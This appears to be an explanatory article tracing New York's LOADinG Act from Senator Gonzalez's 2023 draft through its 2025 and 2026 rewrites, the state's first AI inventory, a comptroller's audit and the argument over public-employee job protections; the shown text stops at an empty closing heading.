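# Kristen Gonzalez, the LOADinG Act and New York's Rules on Government Use of AI

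## How the LOADinG Act was written and what it required when signed, 2023 to December 2024

The LOADinG Act, short for Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government, is a New York State law about software that state agencies use to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in June 2023, both houses of the legislature passed it on 6 June 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 21 December 2024. The signed text required human control of automated systems that affected benefits or rights, required agencies to test those systems for bias and publish the results, and barred the state from using them to displace its own workers. These duties were to begin a year after signing, but they never took effect in that form because the legislature replaced most of the act in February 2025, in the first of three rewrites.

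### Gonzalez and the decisions New York had already automated

Gonzalez, a Democrat, won her seat in 2022 in a newly redrawn district covering part of north-western Queens. *Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver's Licenses* (Koprowski, 2024) describes her as a former aide to Barack Obama and Senator Chuck Schumer. She chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, which handled her bill. The New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists her as chair of the Elections Committee.

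When Gonzalez wrote the bill, state agencies already used automated systems to issue driver's licences, award public benefits, process applications for low-income housing and review state taxes, according to a list from her office that Quinlan reported in *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI*.

The tax department has used predictive fraud software, the Case Identification Selection System, since 2003, according to Williams (2024) in *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*. The department credited that system, other statistical programs and a team of fraud specialists with stopping more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013. Much of its other automation is simpler. Argi O'Leary, a deputy commissioner until 2021, described business rules that process returns, issue refunds, pick taxpayers for audit and collect overdue debts, and she knew of no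 AI in the department's work. Every draft of Gonzalez's bill also covered this simpler software, because each listed predefined rules alongside machine learning.

In October 2024, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, Gonzalez set out her reasons for it in a newspaper article, *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*, written with Mario Cilento, president of the state's AFL-CIO labour federation. They argued that government decisions can change a person's life and that the tools behind those decisions often have problems with bias, privacy and security. Their first example was the systems from the consulting firm Deloitte that twenty-five states relied on to run Medicaid or other benefit programmes. States had found errors that wrongly denied or cancelled people's benefits and took years and millions of dollars to fix. Their second example was COMPAS, an algorithm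 used since 2009 to predict whether a criminal defendant will offend again. ProPublica found it racially biased in 2016, and researchers found in 2018 that it was no more accurate than people with no training. Gonzalez and Cilento cited no failure at a New York agency. They argued for checking systems before harm appeared, because mistakes can stay hidden for years once software has replaced the experts who would have noticed them.

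### From a ban to human review

The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), which Gonzalez introduced on 5 June 2023, would have barred agencies from using automated decision-making in any function that related to a public service or affected a legal right, unless a law specifically authorised it. The legislature would have had to approve each use, so the bill's name fits this first draft better than the law that followed. The restriction applied with or without meaningful human review of the decisions, and it made no exception for ordinary office programs. Before using a system, an agency would also have had to complete a short written impact assessment that described the system's aims, design and training data and tested it for accuracy and discrimination. These requirements were to take effect thirty days after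 the bill became law.

The New York State Senate's print of 31 January 2024 kept the ban but narrowed it. It replaced "any public service" with any "public assistance benefit", a term that included cash aid, child care, housing, unemployment and education assistance. The ban also applied where a system would materially affect someone's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, or would affect a right under statute or the constitution. Agencies still needed a law specifically authorising any system they used for the covered functions. The bill no longer covered spreadsheets, spellcheckers and similar tools. The impact assessment grew to nearly its final length, and agencies got a year to prepare. Gonzalez's committee approved this version by seven votes to none on 12 February.

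The change of approach appeared first in the Assembly. Steven Otis, the sponsor there, introduced the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2024) on 14 March with the Senate's ban intact. The next version, dated 17 May in Open States' *A 9430*, a public log of the bill's progress, removed the ban. Under the New York State Assembly's May print, agencies could use automated systems in benefits and rights decisions without the legislature's permission if a trained person, who understood the system's shortcomings and could alter its decisions, provided "review or oversight".

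The May draft's definition of an automated decision-making system still described software that produces results "without meaningful human review and discretion", wording left over from the ban. An agency could have argued that a system under human review fell outside the definition and was therefore exempt from the rest of the bill. The final text drops "review" from that phrase.

That text dates from 3 June 2024, three days before the vote, when sponsors amended the Senate and Assembly bills to match. The amendment removed the ban from the Senate version, tightened the Assembly's definition of human review, and added a subdivision protecting state employees' jobs, which no earlier version had included. Gonzalez later said in Route Fifty's *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda* that the bill had begun "closer to the name". By October 2024 she and Cilento were telling readers that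 it did not require legislative oversight of automated tools, despite its title.

### What the signed act required

The New York State Senate's final print of the 2024 act defined an automated decision-making system as any software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to automate, support or replace human decisions. The definition covered machine-learning models as well as simpler programs, such as one that checks an applicant's income against a fixed threshold. It excluded calculators, spreadsheets, email and tools for internal tasks such as ordering supplies, as long as they did not materially affect anyone's rights, benefits, safety or welfare.

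An agency, or a contractor acting for it, could use such a system only under meaningful human review if the function

- related to the delivery of a public assistance benefit,
- would have a material impact on a person's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, or
- affected any right that a person has under statute or the constitution.

An agency also could not authorise the procurement of a system, or of a service that relied on one, for any of these functions unless the system was subject to human review.

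"State agency" meant the state's departments, public authorities, boards, commissions and officers. It excluded the legislature and the judiciary, so the act would have covered a state corrections department using a score like COMPAS, but not a court. The definition of a benefit also left out federal programmes, even those that the state administers. One of these is SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, which Gonzalez and Cilento had said already used automation. The act would have required human review of software that decided SNAP cases only because of the software's effect on people's welfare or legal rights, and it did not state this explicitly.

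The LOADinG Act defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control of the decision-making process by one or more people. They had to understand the system's risks, limitations and workings, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify any decision it made or recommended. The review also had to be "continued and operational", so a single sign-off at launch would not have been enough.

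It was unclear whether the bill required a person to review every decision. O'Leary told Williams that if a person had to check each output before the agency acted on it, the rule was "unworkable" and at odds with how agencies use these systems. Bill Comiskey, another former deputy commissioner, thought the department might already comply. He said software could flag a return and send out a form letter, but employees had the final say on any tax assessment and the taxpayer could contest it. The statute's wording allows both readings, since it requires control of the "process" and also authority over "the decision under review". Controlling the process would have been a matter of supervision, but checking every decision could have stopped the work of a department that handles millions of returns a year.

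Before using a system in one of the covered functions, the agency had to complete an impact assessment bearing the signature of at least one person responsible for the human review. It had to repeat the exercise at least every two years, and also before any material change that might alter the system's results. Each assessment had to include:

- the system's objectives, and an evaluation of its ability to meet them;
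- a summary of its algorithms, models and AI tools, with the design and training data behind them;
- tests for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination, and mitigations for any differences in outcome between groups;
- cybersecurity risks, privacy risks and foreseeable misuse, with the safeguards against them, and any risks to public health or safety;
- how far the system relied on sensitive and personal data, how the agency used and stored that data, and what control people had over it;
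- the procedure, "if any", for telling affected people about the system and their rights.

The discrimination test covered thirteen characteristics, including race, religion, gender identity, disability and lawful source of income, but not age. The words "if any" in the last item created a separate problem. Michelle Merola, a lawyer whom Williams interviewed, pointed out that the bill required agencies to describe how they notified people but did not clearly require them to notify anyone. She asked whether they were supposed to give notice up front.

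If an assessment found that a system produced discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced, regardless of any other law. The act set no threshold for how much bias was too much. Each assessment had to outline mitigations, but the act had no provision for keeping a system running while the agency repaired it. Adam Thimmesch, a tax professor at the University of Nebraska, supported the aim but saw a problem with the standard. Software built on human inputs will carry some human bias, he told Williams, and a system that discriminates less than the officials it assists may still be an improvement. The act as written held systems to an ideal of no bias rather than comparing them with how the officials would have done without them.

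At least thirty days before putting a system into use, the agency had to send its assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. The act gave none of them power to approve or block a system, though Quinlan described this as a requirement to gain approval. O'Leary objected to the delay. The department changes its filters whenever it discovers a new kind of refund fraud, and she said that if each change needed a new assessment and another thirty days, it would have to hold up returns in the middle of filing season or pay the fraudsters. Her objection depends on the thirty-day wait applying to changed filters as well as new systems. The act clearly required an assessment before a material change, but was less clear about the wait. Patrick Lyons, legislative director of the Public Employees Federation, a state workers' union, defended checking in advance, arguing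 that an agency can correct a discriminatory algorithm more easily before it is in use than afterwards.

Agencies also had to publish the assessments on their websites. They could redact information whose release would substantially harm public health or safety, infringe someone's privacy or significantly weaken the agency's ability to protect its technology. A separate clause, new in the June text, allowed redactions for systems that detect or investigate fraud, identity theft, security incidents and other illegal activity. This clause would have let the tax department keep its fraud filters out of public view, but it did not exempt them from assessment. An agency that redacted information under either provision had to publish a statement explaining how it had reached that decision.

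The act also required a one-time disclosure to the legislature about systems already in use. Every agency using an automated decision-making system had a year to report what the system was, which vendors supplied it, when its use began, what it was for, and how much human discretion it supported or replaced. It also had to list any impact assessments and summarise their results. The disclosure covered all such systems, including those that did not affect benefits or rights, but agencies did not have to make it public.

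The act named no penalty or enforcing body and contained no private right of action, which would have let individuals sue an agency for ignoring the rules. Only the disclosure duty took effect on signing. The rest, including the job protections, was to start on 21 December 2025.

### The job protections as first enacted

The act's employment clauses applied to any use of an automated decision-making system, whether or not it involved benefits or rights, and agencies had to follow them even when a human reviewed the system's decisions. A system could not affect employees' rights under an existing collective bargaining agreement, or a union's relationship with workers or their employer. Its use could not lead to an employee's discharge, displacement or loss of position, and a cut in regular hours, wages or benefits counted as partial displacement. Existing employees kept their civil service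 status, terms of employment and place in a bargaining unit.

Two further clauses protected the work itself. An agency could not transfer state employees' current duties to an automated system, and it could not transfer "future duties and functions ordinarily performed" by them. The bar on future duties reached furthest, because it could apply even if every current employee kept the same job, hours and pay. For example, if the state created a new grant programme and its employees would ordinarily screen the applications, the act on its face stopped the agency from giving that screening to software. The drafting was also rough. The clause on current duties specified a transfer "to an automated decision-making system", while the one on future duties did not say to whom or what the transfer would be. The drafters probably meant the same thing in both places.

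### Passage, signature and the chapter amendment

The Senate passed the bill without debate on 6 June 2024, according to the transcript of the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2024), which records 60 ayes. LegiScan's *NY S07543*, a legislative tracking page, lists the vote as 61 to 0 with one member absent. The Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own identical one and passed it the same day, 113 to 34. The Senate sponsors were all Democrats, but one Republican, Matthew Slater, had signed on to the Assembly version. According to Quinlan, New York was the first state to pass a law of this kind.

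The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 19 December, more than six months later. She signed it two days after that, and Open States' *S 7543* records it as Chapter 674 of that year's laws, with approval memorandum 97. Justin (2024), in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*, quoted her approval statement. Hochul wrote that workers should have a chance to shape the technology and benefit from it, but that "changes were necessary", including clearer disclosures about "automated employment decision-making tools and artificial intelligence systems". Neither term appears in the bill she signed; she was describing a text that the legislature had not yet passed.

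New Yorkers call such a text a chapter amendment. Once the legislature delivers an ordinary bill, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it, according to the state association of counties' *2024 New York State Legislative Session Summary* (2024). She can sign or veto the bill but cannot edit it. If she wants changes, her office agrees on them with the sponsors, often in the months between passage and delivery. She then signs the original, which becomes a numbered chapter of the year's laws. The original remains the law until the legislature passes a second bill, early in the next session, that amends the chapter on the agreed terms.

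The Senate passed the chapter amendment to the LOADinG Act on 10 February 2025. Hochul signed it on 14 February, according to *New York LOADinG Act Amended* in Byte Back, a newsletter on privacy and technology law. The 2024 act had then been law for eight weeks, and its main duties were still ten months from taking effect.

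## How the law was rewritten three times, and what is in force in December 2026

The February 2025 amendment removed most of the 2024 act's safeguards for people affected by automated decisions and kept most of its protections for state employees. In December 2025 Hochul signed a new act that restored impact assessments and extended them to local government, but another amendment repealed them in February 2026, before any agency had to complete one. The job protections remained through each revision and now cover most public employees in the state.

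### The February 2025 amendment

Gonzalez introduced the first chapter amendment on 8 January 2025, eighteen days after Hochul signed the original. The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 822* (2025), took out:

- the requirement of meaningful human review, for both using and buying a system;
- impact assessments, along with the duty to stop using a biased system;
- the one-time disclosure to the legislature about systems already in use;
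- the bar on transferring employees' future duties to software;
- the short title, "LOADinG Act".

A caption on the New York State Senate's website described the bill as "previously known as the LOADinG Act", though people still use the name for the whole series of laws.

The amendment replaced the requirement for human review with a requirement that each state agency publish a yearly list of its automated employment decision-making tools. It defined these as software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to "materially automate or replace" human decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, discipline, promotion and termination. The 2024 act had also covered software that supports human decisions, but the amendment removed the word "support". The new definition clearly covers a program that rejects job applicants before anyone reads their files, but it may not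 cover one that ranks them for a manager who reads every file. Agencies have to describe each tool, say when its use began and summarise its purpose, but they do not have to test it.

The amendment also added section 103-e to the State Technology Law. The section requires the Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) to keep an inventory of state agencies' AI systems and post it on the state's open data website by 30 December each year. Agencies must send in their information at least sixty days earlier, by 31 October. ITS can withhold details if releasing them would endanger the security of state technology or if the freedom of information law exempts them.

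The job protections moved to subdivision 10 of section 80 of the Civil Service Law, a section that otherwise deals mainly with layoffs. Most of the wording stayed the same, including the bans on displacing employees and on transferring their current duties. But the amendment dropped the bar on transferring future duties, so an agency could give new work to software from the start. It also set the protections to expire on 1 July 2028.

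### Which software counts as an AI system

The move also reduced the range of software the protections cover. The 2024 act had applied them to any automated decision-making system, including simple programs that follow fixed rules. Section 80(10) applies only to artificial intelligence systems as defined in section 103-e, and that definition depends on both how the software works and what it affects.

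The software must make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set, and it must use "model inference" to do so. The definition includes machine learning, large language models, natural language processing and computer vision. It excludes basic calculations, basic automation and rule-based systems in which a predefined trigger starts a predetermined action. A program that rejects every applicant above a fixed income limit is not an AI system, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote. A model that has learned from past cases to estimate who is ineligible counts as one, although both programs could wrongly refuse the same applicant.

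The system must also be one that may "directly impact the public", meaning that it would control, materially affect or meaningfully influence activities that bear on the public's safety, welfare or rights. The examples include decisions about benefits, policing, housing, hiring and child welfare. A model that forecasts how much paper an office will need would not qualify. It is less clear whether a chatbot that helps an official draft letters would. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law from a free-market think tank, notes that such an assistant might fall outside a narrow reading because it decides nothing itself.

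### Dates, reasons and a thin public record

The February 2025 amendment brought the start of the 2024 act's main duties forward from 21 December to 1 July 2025, and its own repeals took effect the same day. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, an online copy of the assessment section, therefore carries the note "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025". The human review requirement also ended that day. The repeal came before the deadline for the one-time disclosure to the legislature.

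According to the Manhattan Institute, Gonzalez wrote in her sponsor memorandum that the amendment would streamline the accountability and transparency provisions and address concerns that some of them were unnecessarily burdensome. It would also codify the labour protections. Comiskey, the former tax official, had complained about the burden before the signing, telling Williams that the bill was "overkill". The tax department declined to comment, and there is no public evidence that its needs prompted the amendment.

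The negotiations left little public record, so the public can compare the two bills but cannot see who asked for which change. Such amendments are common in New York. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hochul has amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate.

In March 2025, Gonzalez told Route Fifty that she had passed her bill and "got a chapter version of that bill signed by the governor", which she called "the public sector AI and worker protection law". She was proud of the new lists of employment tools and of the job protections, which she considered urgent because federal workers were facing layoffs and automation. In the published interview, she did not mention the loss of human review and impact assessments. She also said that the inventory covered automated decision-making tools, but section 103-e is narrower because it excludes rule-based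 software.

### The December 2025 act

Gonzalez introduced a new bill on 23 April 2025, before the February amendment had taken effect. Both houses passed it in June, and Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. In a memorandum on the New York State AFL-CIO's website (2025), a teachers' union argued that governments at all levels were using AI to determine eligibility for benefits and process records, often without oversight or the knowledge of the people using the services.

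The New York State Senate's *S. 7599--C* (2025) restored the impact assessment requirements almost word for word in a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law. It also restored the duties to publish the assessments and to stop using a biased system. The act called the software an "automated decision-making tool" and defined the term broadly enough to cover rule-based programs again. It excluded employment tools, which the February 2025 amendment already covered.

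Article 5 applied to every "government agency", which included counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, public universities, police and fire districts, public authorities and any other body exercising governmental power. Unlike the 2024 act, it did not expressly exclude the legislature and the courts, so it was unclear whether it covered them. The assessments were also no longer limited to decisions about benefits and rights. For example, a town that used software to choose which buildings to inspect might have had to assess it. Each agency would have had to publish a list of its tools every year.

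The December 2025 act only partly restored human review. The 2024 act had made it a condition of using a system. The 2025 act instead mentioned it when describing which tools needed an assessment, namely those "permitted under section five hundred two" with such review. But section 502 only required agencies to list their tools and set no conditions for using them. The drafters had apparently carried the phrase over from the 2024 act, where the corresponding section did set conditions. An agency could have argued that a tool running without human review needed no assessment.

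Article 5 was to take effect on 19 December 2026, one year after the signing. The New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025), the online copy of the assessment section, gives 12 December 2026, which does not match the signing date. The rest of the act took effect at once, including a requirement that ITS keep a second inventory, covering automated decision-making tools. Read literally, the act required the first edition of this inventory by 30 December 2025, eleven days after the signing, and the agencies' information two months before that.

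The act also extended job protections to school districts, boards of cooperative educational services (shared services for school districts), the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY) and community colleges. It applied the protections to automated decision-making tools as well as AI systems. But the clauses for schools and colleges were carelessly drafted. They barred the transfer of duties performed by "employees of the state", wording copied from the Civil Service Law, when they should have named the schools' and colleges' own staff.

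### The February 2026 amendment

Hochul signed the second chapter amendment on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50, eight weeks after the act it changed. The New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) repealed all of Article 5, the second inventory and a disclosure to the legislature that the December 2025 act had revived. The assessments were still ten months from taking effect. The Manhattan Institute reports that the sponsor memorandum describes the bill as "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter", which does not explain the repeal.

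Local governments, school districts and public universities now have to list only their automated employment decision-making tools, and only "to the extent feasible". That limit applies both to publishing a list and to including particular details in it. The amendment does not define the phrase, so a small town could argue that it lacks the staff to produce a list. State agencies have no such allowance. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a public employees' union, tells members that employers "must disclose" these tools and omits the qualification.

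The job protections expanded again, and section 80(10) now names employees of counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts, as well as school districts and the state. The amendment corrected the school clauses and wrote separate protections for SUNY, CUNY and community colleges. It also limited the protections to AI systems once more, so they no longer cover rule-based software. The changes apply from the date the December 2025 act took effect, which is why CSEA gives 19 December 2025 as the start of protection for local employees.

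The amendment set the December 2025 act to expire on 1 July 2028, the date already fixed for section 80(10). The amendment's new sections have no expiry clause of their own, but they take effect "in the same manner" as that act. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* (2026) marks the local disclosure duty as ending on 1 July 2028. On the same reading, the new protections for university staff also end then.

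The February 2026 amendment repealed Article 5 outright, and the contents page of the New York State Senate's *State Technology Law* (2026) stops at Article 4. However, the Senate's web page for the article, *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026), has a note that it ends on 1 July 2028, which can mislead readers into thinking it applies until then.

| | 2024 act | February 2025 amendment | December 2025 act | February 2026 amendment |
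|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 21 December 2024 | 14 February 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Chapter | 674 of 2024 | 96 of 2025 | 711 of 2025 | 86 of 2026 |
| Human review | Required for decisions on benefits and rights; never took effect | Repealed | Mentioned only in the assessment rules | Repealed |
| Impact assessments | State agencies; never took effect | Repealed | All government agencies, from December 2026 | Repealed before taking effect |
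| Yearly lists on agency websites | None | Employment tools, state agencies | All automated decision-making tools, all government agencies, from December 2026 | Employment tools only; local bodies and universities "to the extent feasible" |
| ITS inventory | None | AI systems | AI systems and automated decision-making tools | AI systems |
| Employees with job protections | State | State | State, schools, public universities and community colleges | The same, plus counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts |
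| Software the job protections cover | Automated decision-making systems, including rule-based ones | AI systems | AI systems and automated decision-making tools | AI systems |
| Bar on transferring future duties | Yes; never took effect | Repealed | Not restored | Not restored |
| Expiry | None | Job protections, 1 July 2028 | Section 80(10) only, 1 July 2028 | Job protections and local lists, 1 July 2028 |

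### One model under each version

Suppose a state agency wants to use a machine-learning model to flag unemployment claims for denial, and its claims examiners currently do this screening themselves. The 2024 act would have required trained staff to control the process, with authority to overrule the model. The agency would have had to assess the model for bias before using it and publish the results. The act would also have barred the agency from transferring the examiners' screening work to the model.

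The February 2025 amendment kept only the last of those restrictions. The model is an AI system because it has learned from data and influences who receives benefits, so the agency must report it to ITS for the inventory. The agency's own list does not cover the model, because it makes no decisions about the agency's personnel. The agency may use the model to flag claims alongside the examiners, but may not transfer their existing screening work to it. This law gives a wrongly flagged claimant no right to human review, but the claimant keeps the ordinary right to appeal a denial.

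The December 2025 act would have brought back the assessment and added a public listing on the agency's website, both from December 2026. The February 2026 amendment returned the agency to its legal position under the February 2025 amendment.

The results differ for a benefits calculator that applies a fixed formula to a claimant's past wages and rejects anyone below a threshold. The 2024 act covered it, because the act's exemption for calculators did not extend to software that materially affects people's benefits. The February 2025 amendment excluded it, the December 2025 act covered it again, and the February 2026 amendment excluded it a second time. The agency does not currently have to report the calculator to ITS. Section 80(10) would not prohibit the agency from moving the examiners' work into the calculator, though a union contract might.

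A county does not decide unemployment claims, but it could use the same kind of model in its own rent-relief programme. Neither the 2024 act nor the February 2025 amendment covered counties. The December 2025 act would have required the county to assess the model and list it publicly from December 2026. Now the county has to do neither, and the ITS inventory includes only state agencies' systems, so it does not cover the model. The county still may not use the model to displace its caseworkers or take over their current duties, but that rule does not protect residents applying for help.

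### What is in force now

In December 2026 the law imposes these duties:

- State agencies must publish a yearly list of their automated employment decision-making tools. This duty has no expiry date. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* (2026) shows only a change of heading in 2028.
- ITS must publish a yearly inventory of state agencies' AI systems and send copies to the governor and legislative leaders. This duty has no expiry date either.
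- Local governments, school districts and public universities must publish yearly lists of their employment tools to the extent feasible, until 1 July 2028.
- State and local public employers, including schools and public universities, may not use AI systems to displace employees or take over their current duties, until 1 July 2028.

None of these provisions requires human review or an impact assessment, and none requires an agency to tell people that software helped decide their case.

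The next deadline is 30 December 2026, when state agencies' second yearly lists and the second edition of ITS's inventory are due. It is the first deadline for local governments, school districts and public universities. They will have only one more, in December 2027, before their duty expires, unless the legislature extends it.

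## The rules in practice and the dispute over public jobs

ITS published the state's first inventory of government AI on 30 December 2025. It listed 19 systems at 13 of New York's roughly 100 agencies and omitted several that were already publicly known. The job protections have caused more argument. Two think tanks say the protections will keep the state from automating routine work, while public employees' unions say they keep trained people in charge of government decisions. No court is known to have ruled on what the protections mean.

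### The first inventory

The inventory is a table on the state's open data website. Its catalogue page, NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), lists fields for the agency's name, the vendor, the product, the system's main AI capability and a description of its purpose and use, but none for error rates, bias tests or human review. Section 103-e requires information on purpose and uses and lets ITS choose the other fields.

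Some of the entries are for everyday software, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The Department of State, for example, uses Google Translate on its forms. Other entries are for tools that affect people more directly. The Office for the Aging supplies companion robots to lonely older people, and the Labor Department uses a hiring platform called Eightfold to match jobseekers with employers.

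A jobseeker can learn from the inventory that the Labor Department uses Eightfold and what for, but not that the platform faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening practices. The department told New York Focus that it had completed a risk assessment. It did so under ITS's policy on acceptable uses of AI, since no statute now requires one. The 2024 act would probably have made the department publish its assessment. In June 2026 ITS dropped a rule that certain agencies, including the Labor Department, carry out these assessments jointly with ITS. Gonzalez had asked the ITS director, Dru Rai, about Eightfold at a budget hearing that February. He answered that ITS was there to help, but that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk".

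New York Focus found several systems missing:

- facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has used since 2010 to detect fraud, although two of its other tools appear;
- the State Police's use of Dataminr, a service that watches for threats;
- software that a subcontractor of the Office of Children and Family Services uses to monitor and train caseworkers;
- chatbots at seven or more county social services departments.

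Some of these omissions may be lawful. ITS can withhold entries for security reasons, and Rai guessed that this was why the list was "smaller than it should be", but ITS has not disclosed how many it withheld. Security is a weak explanation for omitting the DMV's software, which the public already knew about. Section 103-e also lists computer vision, the technology behind facial recognition, as a form of AI. The statute covers only state agencies, so it does not apply to the county chatbots. However, ITS's policy also applied to some county departments that work closely with the state, and Onondaga County said it would take part in the next round.

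Dataminr shows how much the inventory depends on each agency's reading of the definition. The state's homeland security division reported using the product, but the State Police do not appear in the inventory. A police spokesperson said the force used Dataminr only for notifications, and did not say whether it had submitted any systems to ITS. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that agencies could also disagree about software that ranks permit applications or flags cases for investigation. Officials might consider such tools internal even though they affect who gets a permit or is investigated.

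The inventory also omits AI that the state pays for but does not operate. The Division of Criminal Justice Services funds licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors for local police. It told New York Focus that ITS had found no qualifying AI among its own products and that it does not track the AI its grant recipients use. Hochul announced another $75 million for this programme in July 2026.

According to a disclaimer published with the inventory, ITS has not independently validated the agencies' reports. Gonzalez blamed the gaps on Hochul, who she said had weakened the legislature's transparency provisions. The power to withhold details came from the February 2025 amendment, which Gonzalez herself sponsored, although New York Focus traced it to the act signed in 2024.

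The lists of employment tools are harder to check. Each state agency posts its own list, the law does not provide for a central index, and none of the lists turns up readily in a web search. Only agencies that use such tools have to publish a list, so if an agency's website has none, a job applicant cannot tell whether the agency uses no such tools or has ignored the law.

### The comptroller's audit

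State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli had warned in April 2025 that the inventory would be incomplete. His audit, which spanned January 2019 to November 2024, covered ITS's statewide policy and the use of AI at four agencies: the Office for the Aging, the corrections department, the DMV and the Department of Transportation. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the auditors found that the policy ran to eight pages, contained two sentences on managing bias and referred agencies to federal policies for more detail. None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias.

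The DMV had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, contrary to a determination by ITS. The software was still missing from the inventory eight months after the audit. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls but had no formal plan to reduce bias or measure errors, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025), an article on a regional news site. The vendor said it had reduced bias, but the auditors could not verify this. The Office for the Aging had no internal review process for its AI companion and no data protections in the contract. The inventory lists the office's companion robots, but its published fields include no obvious place to record such problems.

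DiNapoli made seven recommendations, including a stronger central policy, staff training and regular audits. ITS replied that its first chief AI officer, Shreya Amin, was already building a governance framework and providing more training. ITS had also revised its policy in March 2025 in response to the findings. The DMV disputed some of the criticism but agreed to make changes. In *New York State needs better oversight* (2025), DiNapoli wrote that the state's use of AI was still "running well ahead of the state's ability to manage it". He credited the February 2025 amendment with strengthening the rules, and he planned to propose a law requiring independent audits.

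The Manhattan Institute cites the audit as evidence that New York implemented its disclosure rules slowly while the job protections took effect automatically. But the audit period ended before Hochul signed the 2024 act, so the auditors assessed the policy that preceded it. The gaps in the December 2025 inventory are better evidence for the institute's point.

### The case against the job protections

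The Empire Center, an Albany think tank that favours lower public spending, objected as soon as Hochul signed the 2024 act. It called the law "an early Christmas present" for public employees' unions. It argued that the unions, especially the Public Employees Federation (PEF), had used concerns about ethics and accuracy as a pretext for protecting jobs.

The unions say openly that they want to protect jobs. According to PEF (2026), its president, Wayne Spence, told a June 2026 summit that Gonzalez and Rai attended, "AI must not come at the price of union jobs." They also say that experienced staff protect the public. Gonzalez and Cilento wrote of the "critical role of trained workers" in government decisions. In their memorandum supporting the December 2025 act, New York State United Teachers (2025) argued that human judgement must come first where a decision could change someone's life.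 That act would have restored impact assessments, so the union's support for it counts against the charge of pretext.

The safety argument fits the 2024 act better than the law now in force. Section 80(10) keeps an official in charge of a decision only if making that decision is already part of an employee's job. The teachers' memorandum described the February 2025 amendment as requiring continued human review, but the amendment had repealed that requirement.

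The Empire Center also argued that the law would make services slower and more expensive, and pointed to the benefits of earlier automation. The number of state clerical employees fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to 14,700 in 2023. Over the past decade, three public authorities replaced about 2,000 toll collectors with automated systems. The centre said this had saved money and improved air quality, safety and travel times.

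These examples show what would have been lost under a broad ban on automation, but the current law would not have stopped most of the clerical decline. Word processors and email do not make predictions or decisions from a model, so they are not AI systems under section 103-e. Tolling is less clear, because a program that charges a fixed fee when it detects a transponder follows a rule, while a camera that reads number plates uses computer vision. For the camera, a court would have to decide whether reading the plate meaningfully influences the public's safety, welfare or rights.

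In 2026 the Manhattan Institute made a stronger objection, to the ban on transferring current duties. An agency can break that rule without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's pay, for example by letting an AI system sort applications and moving the clerks who did it to more useful work. The institute argues that AI saves governments the most money on this kind of processing, intake and drafting. The February 2026 amendment multiplied the number of employers affected. Local governments and school districts outside New York City had 452,298 full-time employees in 2022. The institute's critique is not wholly independent of the Empire Center's, because Ken Girardin, who criticised the act as an Empire Center analyst soon after it passed, now works at the institute.

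PEF answers that AI should "augment the work of PEF members, not diminish or replace it". Some of the Manhattan Institute's own evidence supports that approach. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 14% on average with an AI assistant, and a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. In both cases the employees used AI to do their own work faster. The law's bar on transferring duties to AI need not prevent that, although a strict reading might count having AI draft a letter as a transfer. The institute overstates the law's effect when it writes that it prevents "almost any productivity improvements" from AI. Its argument is stronger for systems that would take over a whole task.

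### How the unions shaped and describe the law

The Professional Staff Congress, which represents academic and administrative staff at CUNY, worked with the teachers' union and legislators on the wording of the extension to universities and schools, according to Paul's *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI*. In a Professional Staff Congress survey of about 450 CUNY administrative staff, 21% said AI tools were already part of their job duties, and 45% were concerned that they or their colleagues could lose their jobs because of AI. The union does not say how it chose the respondents, so the figures may not represent the whole workforce.

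The union's president, James Davis, called the law "an important new legal tool" and said it requires CUNY to report publicly on its uses of AI. The law requires reporting only on employment tools, so CUNY would not have to report a chatbot that advises students. Paul also describes impact assessments as a current requirement, although they had been repealed.

The union and the Manhattan Institute disagree about what happens when employees leave. Sources in the union told Paul that CUNY could still shrink its workforce through attrition, by not replacing people who retire or resign. The institute says the bar on transfers prevents this, because the work left behind still could not be automated. The answer depends on the words "currently performed", and the law doesn't specify the date on which they apply. If the test is what employees do on the day of the transfer, an agency could leave a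 post empty until nobody performs its duties and then automate them. If other employees in the same office still do the same work, the bar would probably apply. The legislature deleted the clause on future duties, which would have covered work that employees ordinarily perform but no longer do, and this deletion supports the union's reading.

### "Displacement" and the lack of rulings

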